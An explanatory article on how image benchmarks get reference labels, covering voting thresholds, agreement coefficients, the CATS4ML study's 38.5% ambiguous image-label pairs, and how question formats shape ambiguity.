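# How much of an image benchmark a large pool of raters can label, and what to do with the rest

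## What it means for a benchmark image to have a label

An image benchmark is a fixed set of pictures with stored answers, used to measure how well a computer vision model recognises what a picture shows. The model gives its own answer for each picture without seeing the stored one, and a program compares the two. The stored answer is called the reference label, or "ground truth" in many papers. It usually comes from raters, people who answer a question about each picture, often for pay. Because any rater can make a mistake or misread the task, benchmark builders commonly ask several raters the same question and combine their answers, but on some pictures the raters never agree.

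An item is whatever the program scores on its own. In the simplest case, accuracy is a fraction:

accuracy = (items on which the model's answer equals the reference label) ÷ (all items scored)

A model that matches 45,000 of 50,000 reference labels has an accuracy of 90%. If an item has no reference label, there is nothing to compare the model's answer with, so the model's accuracy on that item is undefined, not low. Gala observes in the lecture slides *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* that the usual procedure treats every label as fully correct and as the only valid answer. That can be a large assumption. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, a Google Research study by Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), 38.5% of the items had no answer that enough raters shared.

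### Choosing a class, or judging a proposed one

Image benchmarks test models on two different tasks. In one, each item is a whole image, and the model chooses a class for it. ImageNet is the best-known benchmark of this type. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition built on it, which has 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with one reference label out of 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of the same type, has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as "cat", "ship" and "truck", with 10,000 of the images set aside for testing.

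One label per image is awkward when the image shows more than one thing. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture of a strawberry and an apple labelled only "strawberry". Labelling every object in every picture would have cost too much, so the organisers let a model name up to five classes and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. Under this top-5 rule, a model that names both fruits is correct, but a model that names only the apple is still marked wrong because the reference label hasn't changed.

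An image's label also depends on the list of classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* specifies that "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, that "truck" covers only big trucks, and that pickup trucks belong to neither. A rule like that settles such cases before raters see the images. The ImageNet organisers chose their 1,000 classes so that none is a subtype of another, but Gala still lists pairs that may overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "sofa" and "studio couch". Two raters could agree about what is in a picture of one of these objects and still choose different labels.

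In the other task, raters judge whether a proposed label applies to an image. Open Images, a collection of 9.2 million photographs from Flickr, uses this task because it has 19,794 classes, far more than a rater could learn. In *The Open Images Dataset V4*, Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) had image classifiers propose labels and then asked people to check whether each proposed class was present. Each item is an image-label pair. A photograph of a child eating pizza can yield separate items for "child", "pizza" and "smile", each true or false on its own, and "strawberry" and "apple" can both be true of the same image.

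Each image-class pair in Open Images is positive, negative or unknown. "Unknown" means that nobody has checked the pair. An unknown pair differs from one that many people have checked without agreeing, although neither has a reference label.

The two tasks are more alike for the raters than for the model. ImageNet's raters saw the definition of one class with a set of candidate images and marked the images that contained that class, rather than picking from 1,000 classes. So the votes behind an ImageNet label are also judgments of whether a proposed label applies.

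### From votes to a label

Suppose 19 raters look at one photograph with the proposed label "bird" and answer yes, no or unsure. A rater who answers unsure is explicitly saying that they cannot tell. Eleven raters answer yes, five answer no and three answer unsure.

An answer's vote share is the fraction of raters who gave it. Here the shares are 57.9% for yes, 26.3% for no and 15.8% for unsure, and together they make up the item's label distribution. The item gets a label only when the benchmark's builders apply a rule to this distribution.

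One such rule is a simple majority, which requires more than half of the raters to give the same answer, and another is a supermajority, which requires a larger share. Parrish and colleagues set theirs at 66%. They call an item a "clear yes" if at least that share of votes are yes, a "clear no" if at least that share are no, and "ambiguous" otherwise. The outcome for the invented photograph depends on which rule is used.

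| Rule | Yes votes needed | Outcome with 11 yes, 5 no, 3 unsure |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all 19 votes | 10 | yes |
| At least 66% of all 19 votes | 13 | ambiguous |
| At least 66% of the 16 yes and no votes | 11 | yes |

Every row uses the same raters and the same answers. Under a simple majority, the photograph is labeled a bird, and a model that answers "no" has made a mistake. A 66% supermajority makes the item ambiguous, so the same answer can't be counted as a mistake. The label also depends on how the builders treat unsure votes. If they leave those votes out before computing the shares, as in the last row, the yes share rises to 68.8% and the item passes the 66% threshold.

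Items can also be ambiguous for different reasons. Ten yes votes and nine no votes fall short of 66% because the raters disagree, while five yes votes, three no votes and eleven unsure votes fall short because most raters cannot tell. Calling both items "ambiguous" hides this difference, which only the label distribution preserves.

Some benchmarks have no ambiguous items because their labeling rule cannot produce any. For Open Images, Kuznetsova and colleagues took the majority vote of seven raters when they used an online crowd. When they used Google's own trained raters, they assigned three to difficult classes and one to easy classes. If only yes and no answers count, an odd number of raters always yields a majority. A four-to-three vote gives the same label as a unanimous one, and a single rater cannot produce a split vote, so the final label doesn't show disagreement that may well have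 existed.

ImageNet's builders were stricter. They accepted an image for a class only if it received what Russakovsky and colleagues call a "convincing majority" of votes, and they required more agreement for some classes than for others. When the organisers later checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. That figure covers only accepted images, so it doesn't show how many candidates lacked the required agreement. The strawberry picture would also count as correctly labelled.

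The voting rule is one of several decisions that go into a reference label. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is the product of decisions about which sources count, which classes exist and who does the labelling. In one of their examples, investigators trained a model to sort terrain in images of the surface of Mars into 14 types and measured an accuracy of 74%. They then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new classifier, which reached 92%. The right set of labels depends on the purpose, since a team choosing a landing site may or may not need the finer distinctions. A benchmark's voting threshold is also a choice, and readers need to know what it took for an item to get a label before they can interpret an accuracy figure.

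### One number for a whole benchmark

Researchers who publish labelled data often summarise how well their raters agreed in an agreement coefficient, a number for how far the raters agree beyond what chance would give. The allowance for chance is there for a reason: raters who answer "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking at the pictures. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

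α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement. For yes/no answers, with equally many raters on every item, it is the share of differing pairs among all pairs of answers to the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is the share of pairs that would differ if drawn at random from all the answers to all the items. α is 1 when raters agree perfectly (Dₒ = 0) and 0 when they agree no better than chance (Dₒ = Dₑ). It works with any number of raters and with missing answers, so it suits projects where each rater sees only some of the items.

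In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers judge ten items and agree on six, so the observed disagreement Dₒ is 0.4. Of their 20 answers, 14 are of one kind and six of the other. Two of these answers drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095, which means that the observers agreed barely more often than chance would predict, even though they agreed on 60% of the items.

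Such a coefficient cannot measure how much of the benchmark is settled, because both disagreements are averages over the whole dataset. For example, two hypothetical benchmarks might each have 50 items, ten raters per item, and equal numbers of yes and no answers overall. Every item in the first splits nine to one, while the second has 32 unanimous items and 18 that split five to five. The share of differing pairs is 0.2 in both, so both have an alpha of 0.60. But under a 66% rule, the first has no ambiguous items and the second has 18, or 36% of the total.

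*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) describes a related problem for more complex labels, such as translations and boxes drawn around objects. Its two hypothetical datasets both have an alpha of 0.33, but the annotators' answers are much easier to distinguish from chance in one than in the other. The paper also attributes the problem to averaging.

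Alpha can also be misleadingly low when one answer dominates. Suppose two raters judge 100 items, and each answers "yes" once, on different items. They agree on 98 items, but alpha is slightly below zero because two people who almost always answer "no" would agree about that often by chance. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how raters assess academic writing, reports that a few differing answers can push alpha below zero when nearly all answers on a criterion are the same, even though raw agreement is high. For the same reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement alongside alpha.

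Braylan and colleagues cite 0.667 as the lowest alpha that Krippendorff thought acceptable. This threshold is unrelated to the 66% supermajority, despite the similar numbers. Alpha is a chance-corrected average over a dataset, while the supermajority is a share of the votes on a single item. Counting the unsettled items requires applying the supermajority rule to each one.

### Why an item stays ambiguous

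Counting the ambiguous items does not explain them. There are four main reasons why an item may miss the threshold, and only a shortage of votes goes away when more people answer:

- **Too few votes.** With a handful of raters, one careless answer or an unlucky draw of people can keep an item below the threshold.
- **Missing information in the image.** A photograph of a festive meal may not show whether the occasion is Thanksgiving, and a white coat does not prove that its wearer is a physician.
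- **An unclear class.** Nobody has laid down whether a painting of a bird, or a roast chicken, counts as a "bird".
- **Raters who understand the class differently.** Parrish and colleagues show one drawing that nearly all the American raters accepted as a bird, while most of the Indian raters were unsure.

Authors use different names for these causes. Parrish and colleagues call an item ambiguous whatever the reason it fell short. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses "ambiguity" only when the instructions do not determine the answer, and "impossibility" when the data do not. The narrower terms are useful because the remedies differ. Better instructions can settle whether a painted bird counts, but they cannot reveal the date a dinner photo was taken. For items of the second kind, the paper suggests processing the data again or filtering the items out.

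## A benchmark of 10,668 image-label pairs judged by 97 raters

The 38.5% figure comes from a study of entries to a public contest. From January to April 2021, researchers at Google ran CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), which invited people to search Open Images for pictures that image classifiers would mislabel. Parrish and colleagues had 97 paid raters judge the entries. The contest's rules affect how far the results generalize, because the entrants chose which pictures the raters saw.

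### Where the pairs came from

In the slides *CATS4ML*, Aroyo, Paritosh, Wong and colleagues (2021) explain that the organisers gave entrants 1.3 million photographs to search. An entrant submitted an image with one label from a fixed list and scored points if human raters disagreed with the machine's answer for that pair. In one of the organisers' examples, the machine accepted "doughnut" and rejected "bagel" for a pile of ring-shaped bread. The raters rejected "doughnut" and accepted "bagel", so the same photograph could score twice.

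Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) announced the contest in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, asking for unmanipulated examples "that humans can reliably interpret" but that many models would confidently get wrong. Entrants therefore had little reason to submit pictures that people would disagree about.

The announcement listed 24 labels, and 23 of them appear in the study. Eight are objects, such as "bird" and "muffin", and nine are roles or professions, such as "coach" and "nurse". Three are events ("funeral", "Thanksgiving" and "graduation"), and three are concepts that the researchers class as abstract, presumably "child", "smile" and "selfie". The researchers avoided controversial or sensitive topics but deliberately included labels they expected to vary in ambiguity.

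Ten people entered, eight from universities and two from industry, and together they submitted more than 14,000 pairs. Of these, 13,683 met the rules, and 10,668 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. That leaves an average of more than a thousand pairs per entrant, so the habits of a few people could shape the whole collection.

### Two ways of asking

In Task 1, 41 raters judged whether the label applied to the image: 23 in the United States, 13 in India and five in Canada. The design called for 19 ratings per pair: seven from the United States, seven from India and five from Canada. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Parrish and colleagues add that the three answers on the form varied with the label, for example "Bird", "Not Bird" and "Unable to tell". Raters spent an average of 5.6 seconds per pair and could not go back to change an answer. They had no training specific to this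 task, which they did in a system they already used for other labelling work.

With five Canadian raters and five Canadian ratings per pair, the same five people supplied every Canadian vote. No rater in Task 1 gave more than 9,932 ratings, so at least 736 of the 10,668 pairs must lack at least one Canadian vote. The figure of 19 ratings per pair is therefore better read as the planned number than as an exact count for every pair.

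Two members of the research team then reviewed 2,035 pairs and sorted the classifiers' mistakes into seven types, such as a misleading background or an artistic depiction. Their list became part of Task 2, in which 56 new raters, 22 in the United States and 34 in India, judged 8,326 of the pairs. A pair went into Task 2 if at least one of six classifiers classified it differently from the majority in Task 1, or if the Task 1 raters had disagreed significantly. Each pair was to receive 14 ratings, seven from each country.

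The Task 2 form showed a label, a machine's "yes" or "no" for that label, and a link to the image. Raters answered whether the machine was right and, if they thought it was wrong, chose the main reason from the list. They could consult written guidelines and revise earlier answers.

To compare the tasks, the researchers converted the Task 2 answers into judgments about the image. If the machine's answer for "lipstick" was "no" and a rater said it was wrong, the researchers counted that as a yes vote for lipstick. Unsure votes stayed unsure.

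They then applied the 66% rule, counting unsure votes in the total. This required at least 13 of 19 votes in Task 1, 10 of 14 in Task 2, and 22 of 33 for a pair rated in both. The other 2,342 pairs have only Task 1 ratings.

An earlier public release of the CATS4ML data contains an aggregate of five ratings per pair. Parrish and colleagues mention this release but give no results from it, including how many pairs the five ratings settled. Under the same 66% rule, a panel of five would need four matching votes (80%), because three out of five is only 60%.

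### What the raters could not settle

With both tasks combined, 4,300 pairs were a clear yes (40.3%), 2,264 were a clear no (21.2%) and 4,104 were ambiguous (38.5%).

Ten people picked these pairs because they expected a classifier to fail on them, so the 38.5% is not a rate for ordinary photographs. Many pictures that are hard for a classifier are also hard for people. For example, the images that raters disagreed about under "bird" included a sports team's mascot. The scoring rule had the opposite effect, since it rewarded pictures on which the raters would agree that the classifier was wrong. Nobody has measured the net effect. A random sample of Open Images would probably have a smaller ambiguous share, but the study gives no way to estimate it.

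Even within the collection, the share varies widely from label to label.

| Label | Clear yes | Clear no | Ambiguous | Total | Ambiguous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 9 | 19 | 187 | 215 | 87.0% |
| Thanksgiving | 9 | 7 | 78 | 94 | 83.0% |
| Teacher | 13 | 3 | 41 | 57 | 71.9% |
| Funeral | 24 | 23 | 98 | 145 | 67.6% |
| Selfie | 49 | 12 | 91 | 152 | 59.9% |
| Physician | 24 | 6 | 35 | 65 | 53.8% |
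| Firefighter | 69 | 70 | 160 | 299 | 53.5% |
| Bird | 1,305 | 43 | 1,433 | 2,781 | 51.5% |
| Nurse | 19 | 3 | 23 | 45 | 51.1% |
| Bus driver | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50.0% |
| Lipstick | 451 | 20 | 465 | 936 | 49.7% |
| Construction worker | 49 | 60 | 101 | 210 | 48.1% |
| American football | 65 | 27 | 82 | 174 | 47.1% |
| Canoe | 63 | 488 | 382 | 933 | 40.9% |
| Pizza | 87 | 12 | 65 | 164 | 39.6% |
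| Chef | 32 | 214 | 138 | 384 | 35.9% |
| Croissant | 88 | 8 | 41 | 137 | 29.9% |
| Smile | 721 | 53 | 261 | 1,035 | 25.2% |
| Child | 387 | 29 | 88 | 504 | 17.5% |
| Muffin | 19 | 428 | 92 | 539 | 17.1% |
| Athlete | 630 | 14 | 123 | 767 | 16.0% |
| Chopsticks | 108 | 702 | 67 | 877 | 7.6% |
| Graduation | 49 | 3 | 3 | 55 | 5.5% |

The label "bird" accounts for 26% of the pairs and 35% of the ambiguous ones. Without it, the ambiguous share would be 33.9%. If every label had equal weight, the share would be 43.9%. The overall ambiguous share therefore depends partly on how often entrants submitted each label.

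Some of the order is predictable, since a photograph rarely proves that somebody is a coach or a teacher, whereas a graduation usually comes with gowns and caps. Overall, 40.2% of the pairs about concrete objects were ambiguous, against 40.1% of the pairs about roles and professions, but this similarity depends on one large label in each group. Without "bird", the figure for objects falls to 31.8%, and without "athlete", the figure for roles rises to 53.5%.

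The share of ambiguous pairs also depends on what kind of mistake the entrants were looking for. Of the 810 settled "chopsticks" pairs, 702 were a clear no, so entrants had mostly found pictures of other things that a machine might take for chopsticks. People can often reject such lookalikes at a glance. Of the 1,348 settled "bird" pairs, 1,305 were a clear yes, because entrants had looked for birds that a machine would miss, and those tend to be unusual. The gap between 7.6% and 51.5% therefore does not establish that "chopsticks" is a much clearer word than "bird". But this explanation has limits, since most of the settled "canoe" pairs were also a clear no, and 40.9% of all "canoe" pairs were still ambiguous.

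Many pairs missed the threshold because raters were unsure, not because they disagreed. In Task 1, "unsure" was the most frequent answer on 2,039 pairs. None of these could have reached 66% for yes or for no, so all were ambiguous at that stage. They make up 19.1% of the 10,668 pairs. The paper gives 21.5%, which would fit a total of about 9,480 pairs, but it reports no such total.

In the Thanksgiving example, half of the American raters, 60% of the Canadians and 75% of the Indians were unsure whether a festive meal was a Thanksgiving dinner. Nearly everyone else answered yes. Without an "unsure" option, the unsure raters would have had to guess, and the result might have looked like disagreement about the picture or even a clear yes.

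### A second group judges the same pairs

8,326 pairs went through both tasks, so each of these pairs has two results to compare. The published counts add up to 8,325, one short.

| Result in Task 1 | Clear yes in Task 2 | Clear no in Task 2 | Ambiguous in Task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | 2,714 | 6 | 464 | 3,184 |
| Clear no | 9 | 845 | 614 | 1,468 |
| Ambiguous | 1,561 | 325 | 1,787 | 3,673 |
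| Total | 4,284 | 1,176 | 2,865 | 8,325 |

Of the 3,673 pairs that were ambiguous in Task 1, 1,886 (51.3%) got a clear label in Task 2, and the other 1,787 were ambiguous again. The table is not enough evidence that a second round of votes settles half of what a first round leaves open.

Although 1,886 ambiguous pairs became clear, 1,078 clear pairs became ambiguous, so the net gain was only 808 clear pairs. Clear "no" labels became ambiguous more often than clear "yes" labels (41.8% against 14.6%). Only 15 pairs switched from a clear "yes" to a clear "no" or the other way round.

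The table also compares two separate tallies, one of 19 votes and one of 14, rather than adding them together. Nearly everything else about the task changed between the two. Task 2 included none of the Task 1 raters and no Canadians. Its raters had guidelines and were asked about a machine's answer, which they could see. Rejecting that answer also took more work than accepting it, because raters had to choose a reason.

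The displayed answer may have influenced raters. Parrish and colleagues' preprint gives the votes on a few randomly chosen pairs whose label changed. For one picture, 13 of 19 raters accepted "lipstick" in Task 1, but 10 of 14 rejected it in Task 2, where the machine's answer was "no". For another, 14 of 19 raters rejected "canoe" in Task 1, but 10 of 14 accepted it when the machine's answer was "yes". Of the four examples that ended with a new clear label, three moved towards the machine's answer and one moved away. Four pictures are too few to show a general effect. To measure one, researchers would have to give similar raters the same question with and without the machine's answer.

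Chance would change the results for some pairs even if the task stayed the same. Suppose 70% of all possible raters would answer yes to a certain picture and the rest no. If raters answer independently, there is a 67% chance that at least 13 of 19 will answer yes, and a 58% chance that at least 10 of 14 will. The picture would then get different results in the two tasks 47% of the time. Some pairs also entered Task 2 because 19 raters had split on them, and a new group would tend to split less on those where the first split was partly due to chance.

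Some of the 1,886 pairs were borderline and fell on the other side of the threshold, and others changed because the task changed. The 1,787 pairs that were ambiguous to both groups, under both forms of the question, are stronger evidence of a lasting difficulty. But some of them are probably also borderline pairs that missed the threshold twice.

The combined threshold is harder to reach than the second column of the table may suggest. A pair needs 22 of 33 votes, so even a unanimous vote in Task 2 settles it only if at least eight Task 1 raters gave the same answer. In another of the preprint's examples, a picture labelled "bird", six Task 1 raters answered yes, one answered no and 12 were unsure. In Task 2, 13 of 14 answered yes. The pair still counts as ambiguous because it received only 19 yes votes out of 33, or 57.6%.

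Adding the votes together in this example also treats an "unsure" on one question as equivalent to an "unsure" on the other. If Task 2 made raters more willing to choose a definite answer, whether because of the guidelines or because they had a machine's answer to react to, the pooled share combines two different measurements. It still fairly describes these votes, but not how 33 raters would have answered either question alone.

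### Agreement within and between countries

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47 in Task 1 and 0.20 in Task 2. Parrish and colleagues call agreement "only moderate" in both tasks. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) reproduces a common scale on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values up to 0.20 are slight. On that scale, agreement was moderate in Task 1 but slight in Task 2.

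Among the pairs that went through both tasks, fewer were ambiguous in Task 2 (34.4%) than in Task 1 (44.1%), even though Task 2 had the lower alpha. The two alphas cover different sets of pictures, because the researchers left out many easy pairs before Task 2. Clear labels in Task 2 were also mostly "yes", and such an imbalance can lower alpha. Wong and colleagues note that an agreement coefficient reflects the difficulty of the items, the clarity of the guidelines, the raters' qualifications and the balance of the answers. A low value cannot be attributed to any one of these unless the researchers hold the others fixed.

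Their method, cross-replication reliability, extends the idea to two groups of raters. It has the same form and scale as alpha, but every comparison pairs a rater from one group with a rater from the other. Parrish and colleagues used it to compare countries.

In Task 1, this coefficient was 0.54 for Indian and American raters, 0.51 for Americans and Canadians, and 0.47 for Indians and Canadians. The two lower values may partly reflect disagreement among the Canadian raters, whose alpha was only 0.38, because two groups cannot agree closely if the people in one of them disagree among themselves. Wong and colleagues therefore also define a normalised version, which divides the coefficient by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal agreement. It approximates the correlation between the groups' average answers, so a value near 1 means the groups differ little after accounting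 for disagreement within each group.

Parrish and colleagues do not report the normalised figures, but their other results are enough to compute them.

| Groups | Agreement within each group | Agreement between groups | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and US, Task 1 | 0.57 and 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| India and Canada, Task 1 | 0.57 and 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| US and Canada, Task 1 | 0.53 and 0.38 | 0.51 | 1.13 |
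| India and US, Task 2 | 0.36 and 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The American figure of 0.53 comes from the preprint because the 2024 paper repeats India's value where the American one should be. A correlation cannot exceed 1, but an estimate of one can when the quantities used to calculate it are uncertain, and the Canadian quantities are based on five people.

These figures weaken the case for large differences between countries in Task 1. An Indian and an American agreed about as well as two Americans did. The Canadians stand out mostly because they disagreed among themselves. In Task 2 the normalised figure is lower, which could mean that Indian and American raters responded differently to the new form. But agreement among the Americans was so poor that the estimate is not very reliable.

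Raters from different countries can agree on average and still differ over particular pictures. In one of the paper's examples, a drawing of a bird, 67% of American raters answered yes, 60% of Canadians answered no, and every Indian rater was unsure. For another drawing, 92% of Americans answered yes, while most Indians were unsure. No split of seven votes gives 92%, so these examples may not follow the planned seven votes per country.

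The cause of such differences is also unclear. The researchers recorded no personal details about the raters except their location. They suggest that culture influences what people accept as a picture of a bird. That is plausible, but rater pools in different countries may also differ in training or work habits. "Unable to tell" could mean "I don't know what this is" to one group and "this is not a real bird" to another.

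### How much the task, the label and the country explain

Parrish and colleagues also tried to measure the three influences side by side. They first predicted each answer from the rater's identity alone, which captures habits such as answering yes more often than other raters. They then measured, as a number between 0 and 1, how much of the remaining error depended on the task, the label and the rater's country.

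The task, the label and the country together explained 0.159 of it. Some of that share could belong to more than one factor, so the researchers computed the part that only that factor could explain, which was 0.079 for the task, 0.057 for the label and 0.010 for the country. By this measure, the form of the question mattered most and the country least.

The ranking is less certain than it appears. About 84% of the variation remains unexplained, and the analysis had no term for the individual picture. Task 2 had a harder selection of pictures, so some of the apparent task effect could come from the pictures. Each rater also did only one task and belonged to only one country, so removing each rater's habits first also removes some of the average difference between tasks and between countries.

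The order was different in a second analysis, in which the researchers predicted whether an answer was "yes" or something else, allowing each rater and each pair to have its own tendency. They compared models by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, with lower scores being better. Adding the country lowered the AIC by 35, adding the task by 42, and adding the label by 7,642. All three improvements were statistically significant, but with roughly 300,000 ratings even a very small effect would be.

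The score fell most, by a further 10,428, when the model allowed the factors to interact, so that the effect of a rater's country, for example, could differ by label and task. This drop fits the pattern of small average differences between countries and large ones on certain pictures. A single number for "the effect of country" therefore leaves out most of what may be interesting about it. The researchers did not examine which combinations were responsible, and their preprint lists this as a limitation.

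In both analyses, the label and the task matter after allowing for who the raters were. Neither analysis separates the effects of the wording, the displayed machine answer and the guidelines, because all three changed at once. The figures also don't show how many ambiguous pairs a better question would settle. To find out, researchers would need to vary one feature of the form at a time and count the pairs that cross the threshold.

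### Scoring six classifiers

The researchers ran all the pairs through six image classifiers but could score the classifiers only on the 6,564 settled pairs. No classifier contradicted the raters' label on 1,784 of these (27.2%), so the entrants had not found a weakness there. At least one was wrong on the other 72.8%, and all six were wrong on 710 pairs (10.8%). On average, the classifiers matched the raters' label 64.8% of the time.

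All six models were versions of one Google classifier design, developed between 2015 and 2022, so the scores are now of historical interest. Even for those models, the scores are a poor measure of general ability, because entrants chose the pictures to make a classifier fail.

The Task 2 raters' reasons give some idea of what went wrong. The researchers counted a reason if at least a quarter of a pair's raters chose it, and a pair could have several. The most common reason on the 710 hardest pairs, counted for 55% of them, was that the picture showed something that looks like the labelled object, such as a bat in place of a bird. An unusual depiction was a reason for 33% and a misleading background for 30%. Only 26 pairs had "ambiguous meaning of the label" as a reason, partly because the pairs on which raters could not agree had already dropped out.

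The scores here leave out the 4,104 ambiguous pairs, which have no reference label. This conflicts with the purpose of the contest. Aroyo and Paritosh had complained that evaluation sets contain too many easy pictures and miss "the natural ambiguity of real world context". Lease and Paritosh (2022), in *Data Excellence for AI*, describe CATS4ML as a response to that problem and warn that leaving difficult or ambiguous examples out of an evaluation can inflate its results. We can't know whether the models would have done better or worse on the omitted pairs until somebody decides what a good response to an ambiguous picture would be.

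### What the researchers recommend

Parrish and colleagues make three recommendations based on the study. Developers should recruit raters from the communities a model will affect. They should expect variation in every labelling task, however simple it seems, and give up the idea of a single "gold standard". They should also measure ambiguity, comparing results across sessions, forms, groups of raters and characteristics such as location, age and gender.

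The advice to compare results across forms and groups has the best support. Of the pairs used in both tasks, 35.8% changed their result from one task to the other, which a benchmark built from either task alone would not have shown. The evidence for recruiting from affected communities is weaker. The study compared three countries and found little average difference between them in Task 1 after removing disagreement within each country. It did not test whether a model improves when its raters come from the people who will use it. The recommendation may still be right for labels that depend on local knowledge, as the bird drawings suggest.

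The raters settled 6,564 pairs that entrants had chosen for their difficulty, and only 15 pairs reversed from one clear answer to the other, so a single gold-standard label seems a reasonable summary for many of these pictures. The researchers' objection to the gold standard is stronger for the rest. They suspect it would be stronger still for labels such as "violence", where people's judgments are more subjective, but they can't test this with their 23 labels, which they chose to be uncontroversial.

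## Putting the question and offering an "unsure" answer

The two CATS4ML tasks differed in too many ways to show which feature of the form mattered, but other researchers have studied the question put to raters more closely. Raters can confirm or reject one proposed label, choose one class from a list, select every label that could apply, or estimate how likely each label is. Benchmark builders can add an "unsure" answer to most of these formats. These choices affect how many items come out ambiguous, whatever the number of raters.

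### One picture, four formats

In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) describe two workers labelling a picture of an animal. One thinks it is a cheetah or a leopard, and the other thinks it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each can give only one answer, they might choose "leopard" and "jaguar", and the vote is tied. If they can select every label they think possible, "cheetah" gets two votes and the others get one each.

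Suppose ten raters are similarly unsure. Five give "leopard" a 55% chance and "cheetah" 45%, while the other five give "jaguar" 55% and "cheetah" 45%. If they answer according to these beliefs, each of the four formats produces a different result.

| Question | Answers | Result with a 66% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a cheetah, yes or no? | 10 no | clear no |
| Which one of these animals is it? | 5 leopard, 5 jaguar | ambiguous |
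| Which of these animals could it be? | 10 cheetah, 5 leopard, 5 jaguar | cheetah |
| How likely is each animal? | on average, cheetah 45%, leopard 27.5%, jaguar 27.5% | cheetah leads but misses the threshold |

The unanimous "cheetah" in the third row means only that nobody ruled it out, since every rater thinks another animal is more likely. The "clear no" in the first row depends on which label the builders proposed. If they had asked about a leopard, five raters would have said yes and five would have said no.

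### What raters accept when they see one label at a time

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) tested how well raters can identify the right class when asked about one class at a time, as ImageNet's original raters were. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and combined each image's ImageNet label with the top five guesses of ten models. This gave about 14 candidate labels per image.

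Raters then judged each label separately, in a task the researchers call Contains. A rater saw a class description and a grid of 48 images and selected every image that contained the class. Nine raters worked on each grid. At least five images in every grid had the class as their ImageNet label. The researchers used these images to catch careless work and discarded about 10% of the completed grids.

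For nearly 40% of the images, raters selected another label at least as often as the ImageNet label. Some of these images show several objects, so more than one label can be correct. But even when raters saw only one object, they often accepted as many as ten classes for it. Tsipras and colleagues call the question "somewhat leading". A rater who sees a terrier and the name of a terrier breed has little reason to object, especially if they don't know that ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds.

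The ImageNet labels had a slight disadvantage in this comparison. Each had already passed a vote when the benchmark was built, and some had probably passed by luck, so they would tend to score lower in a new vote. The researchers repeated the analysis with five raters instead of nine, which should have made this bias worse, but the results barely changed.

In a follow-up, the Classify task, nine new raters per image saw the most plausible labels side by side. They chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. The researchers ran this task on the 6,761 images for which another label had come close to the ImageNet label or beaten it. Raters now settled on far fewer labels per object. Part of that drop comes from the instructions, which told raters to make their best guess when several labels seemed to fit. The format also limits the count, because nine raters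 who each give one answer can produce at most four labels with two or more votes, whereas the Contains task has no such limit.

The two formats can also give opposite impressions of how ambiguous a benchmark is. Nine raters who cannot tell terrier breeds apart might all accept "Staffordshire bull terrier" for an image and, when asked separately, all accept "American Staffordshire terrier", so both labels would be a clear yes. If the same raters had to choose between the two breeds, they might split five to four, and the image would be ambiguous. Finding few ambiguous cases among proposed labels is therefore weak evidence that raters can identify the class.

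Some of the confusion came from overlapping classes, such as "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". Showing raters the labels side by side cannot resolve this overlap.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

The ten raters in the cheetah example each believed only one label was correct. In other cases, a rater may see the picture clearly and think two answers are reasonable. A painting of a bird, for example, is a bird in one sense and not in another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They study how people rate text, but their argument applies to any question with a fixed set of answers.

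In a forced choice, a rater must pick one answer. A response set contains every answer the rater finds reasonable, so for a yes/no question it can be only yes, only no, or both. A rater who finds both answers reasonable still has to pick one in a forced choice, and the data do not record that they would have accepted the other.

The table gives three hypothetical pictures and assumes that raters who accept both answers choose each half the time.

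| Picture | Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Yes votes in a forced choice | Accept yes at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 45% | 25% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 100% |

All three pictures get 60% yes votes, so they are ambiguous under a 66% rule. But raters disagree about picture A, while nobody objects to a "yes" for picture C. Collecting more forced-choice votes would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

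Guerdan and colleagues prove that this loss is general. Infinitely many mixtures of response sets fit the same forced-choice votes unless the task is "fully specified", meaning it gives raters an answer for every possible response set. For a yes/no question, builders can do this by adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. This differs from "unsure", which a rater might choose because the picture is too dark to make out. A form that offers only "unable to tell" combines both kinds of vote in one count.

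If builders cannot add a third answer, they can ask raters to select every answer they find reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues warn that this may take raters more effort. For existing data, they suggest asking raters both the single-answer and the select-all question about a small sample, then using the responses to estimate how raters choose one answer from those they find reasonable. About 100 items were enough in their experiments. They assume that raters make this choice in the same way for every item in a task, which may not hold for a benchmark that mixes drawings, blurred photographs and unusual objects.

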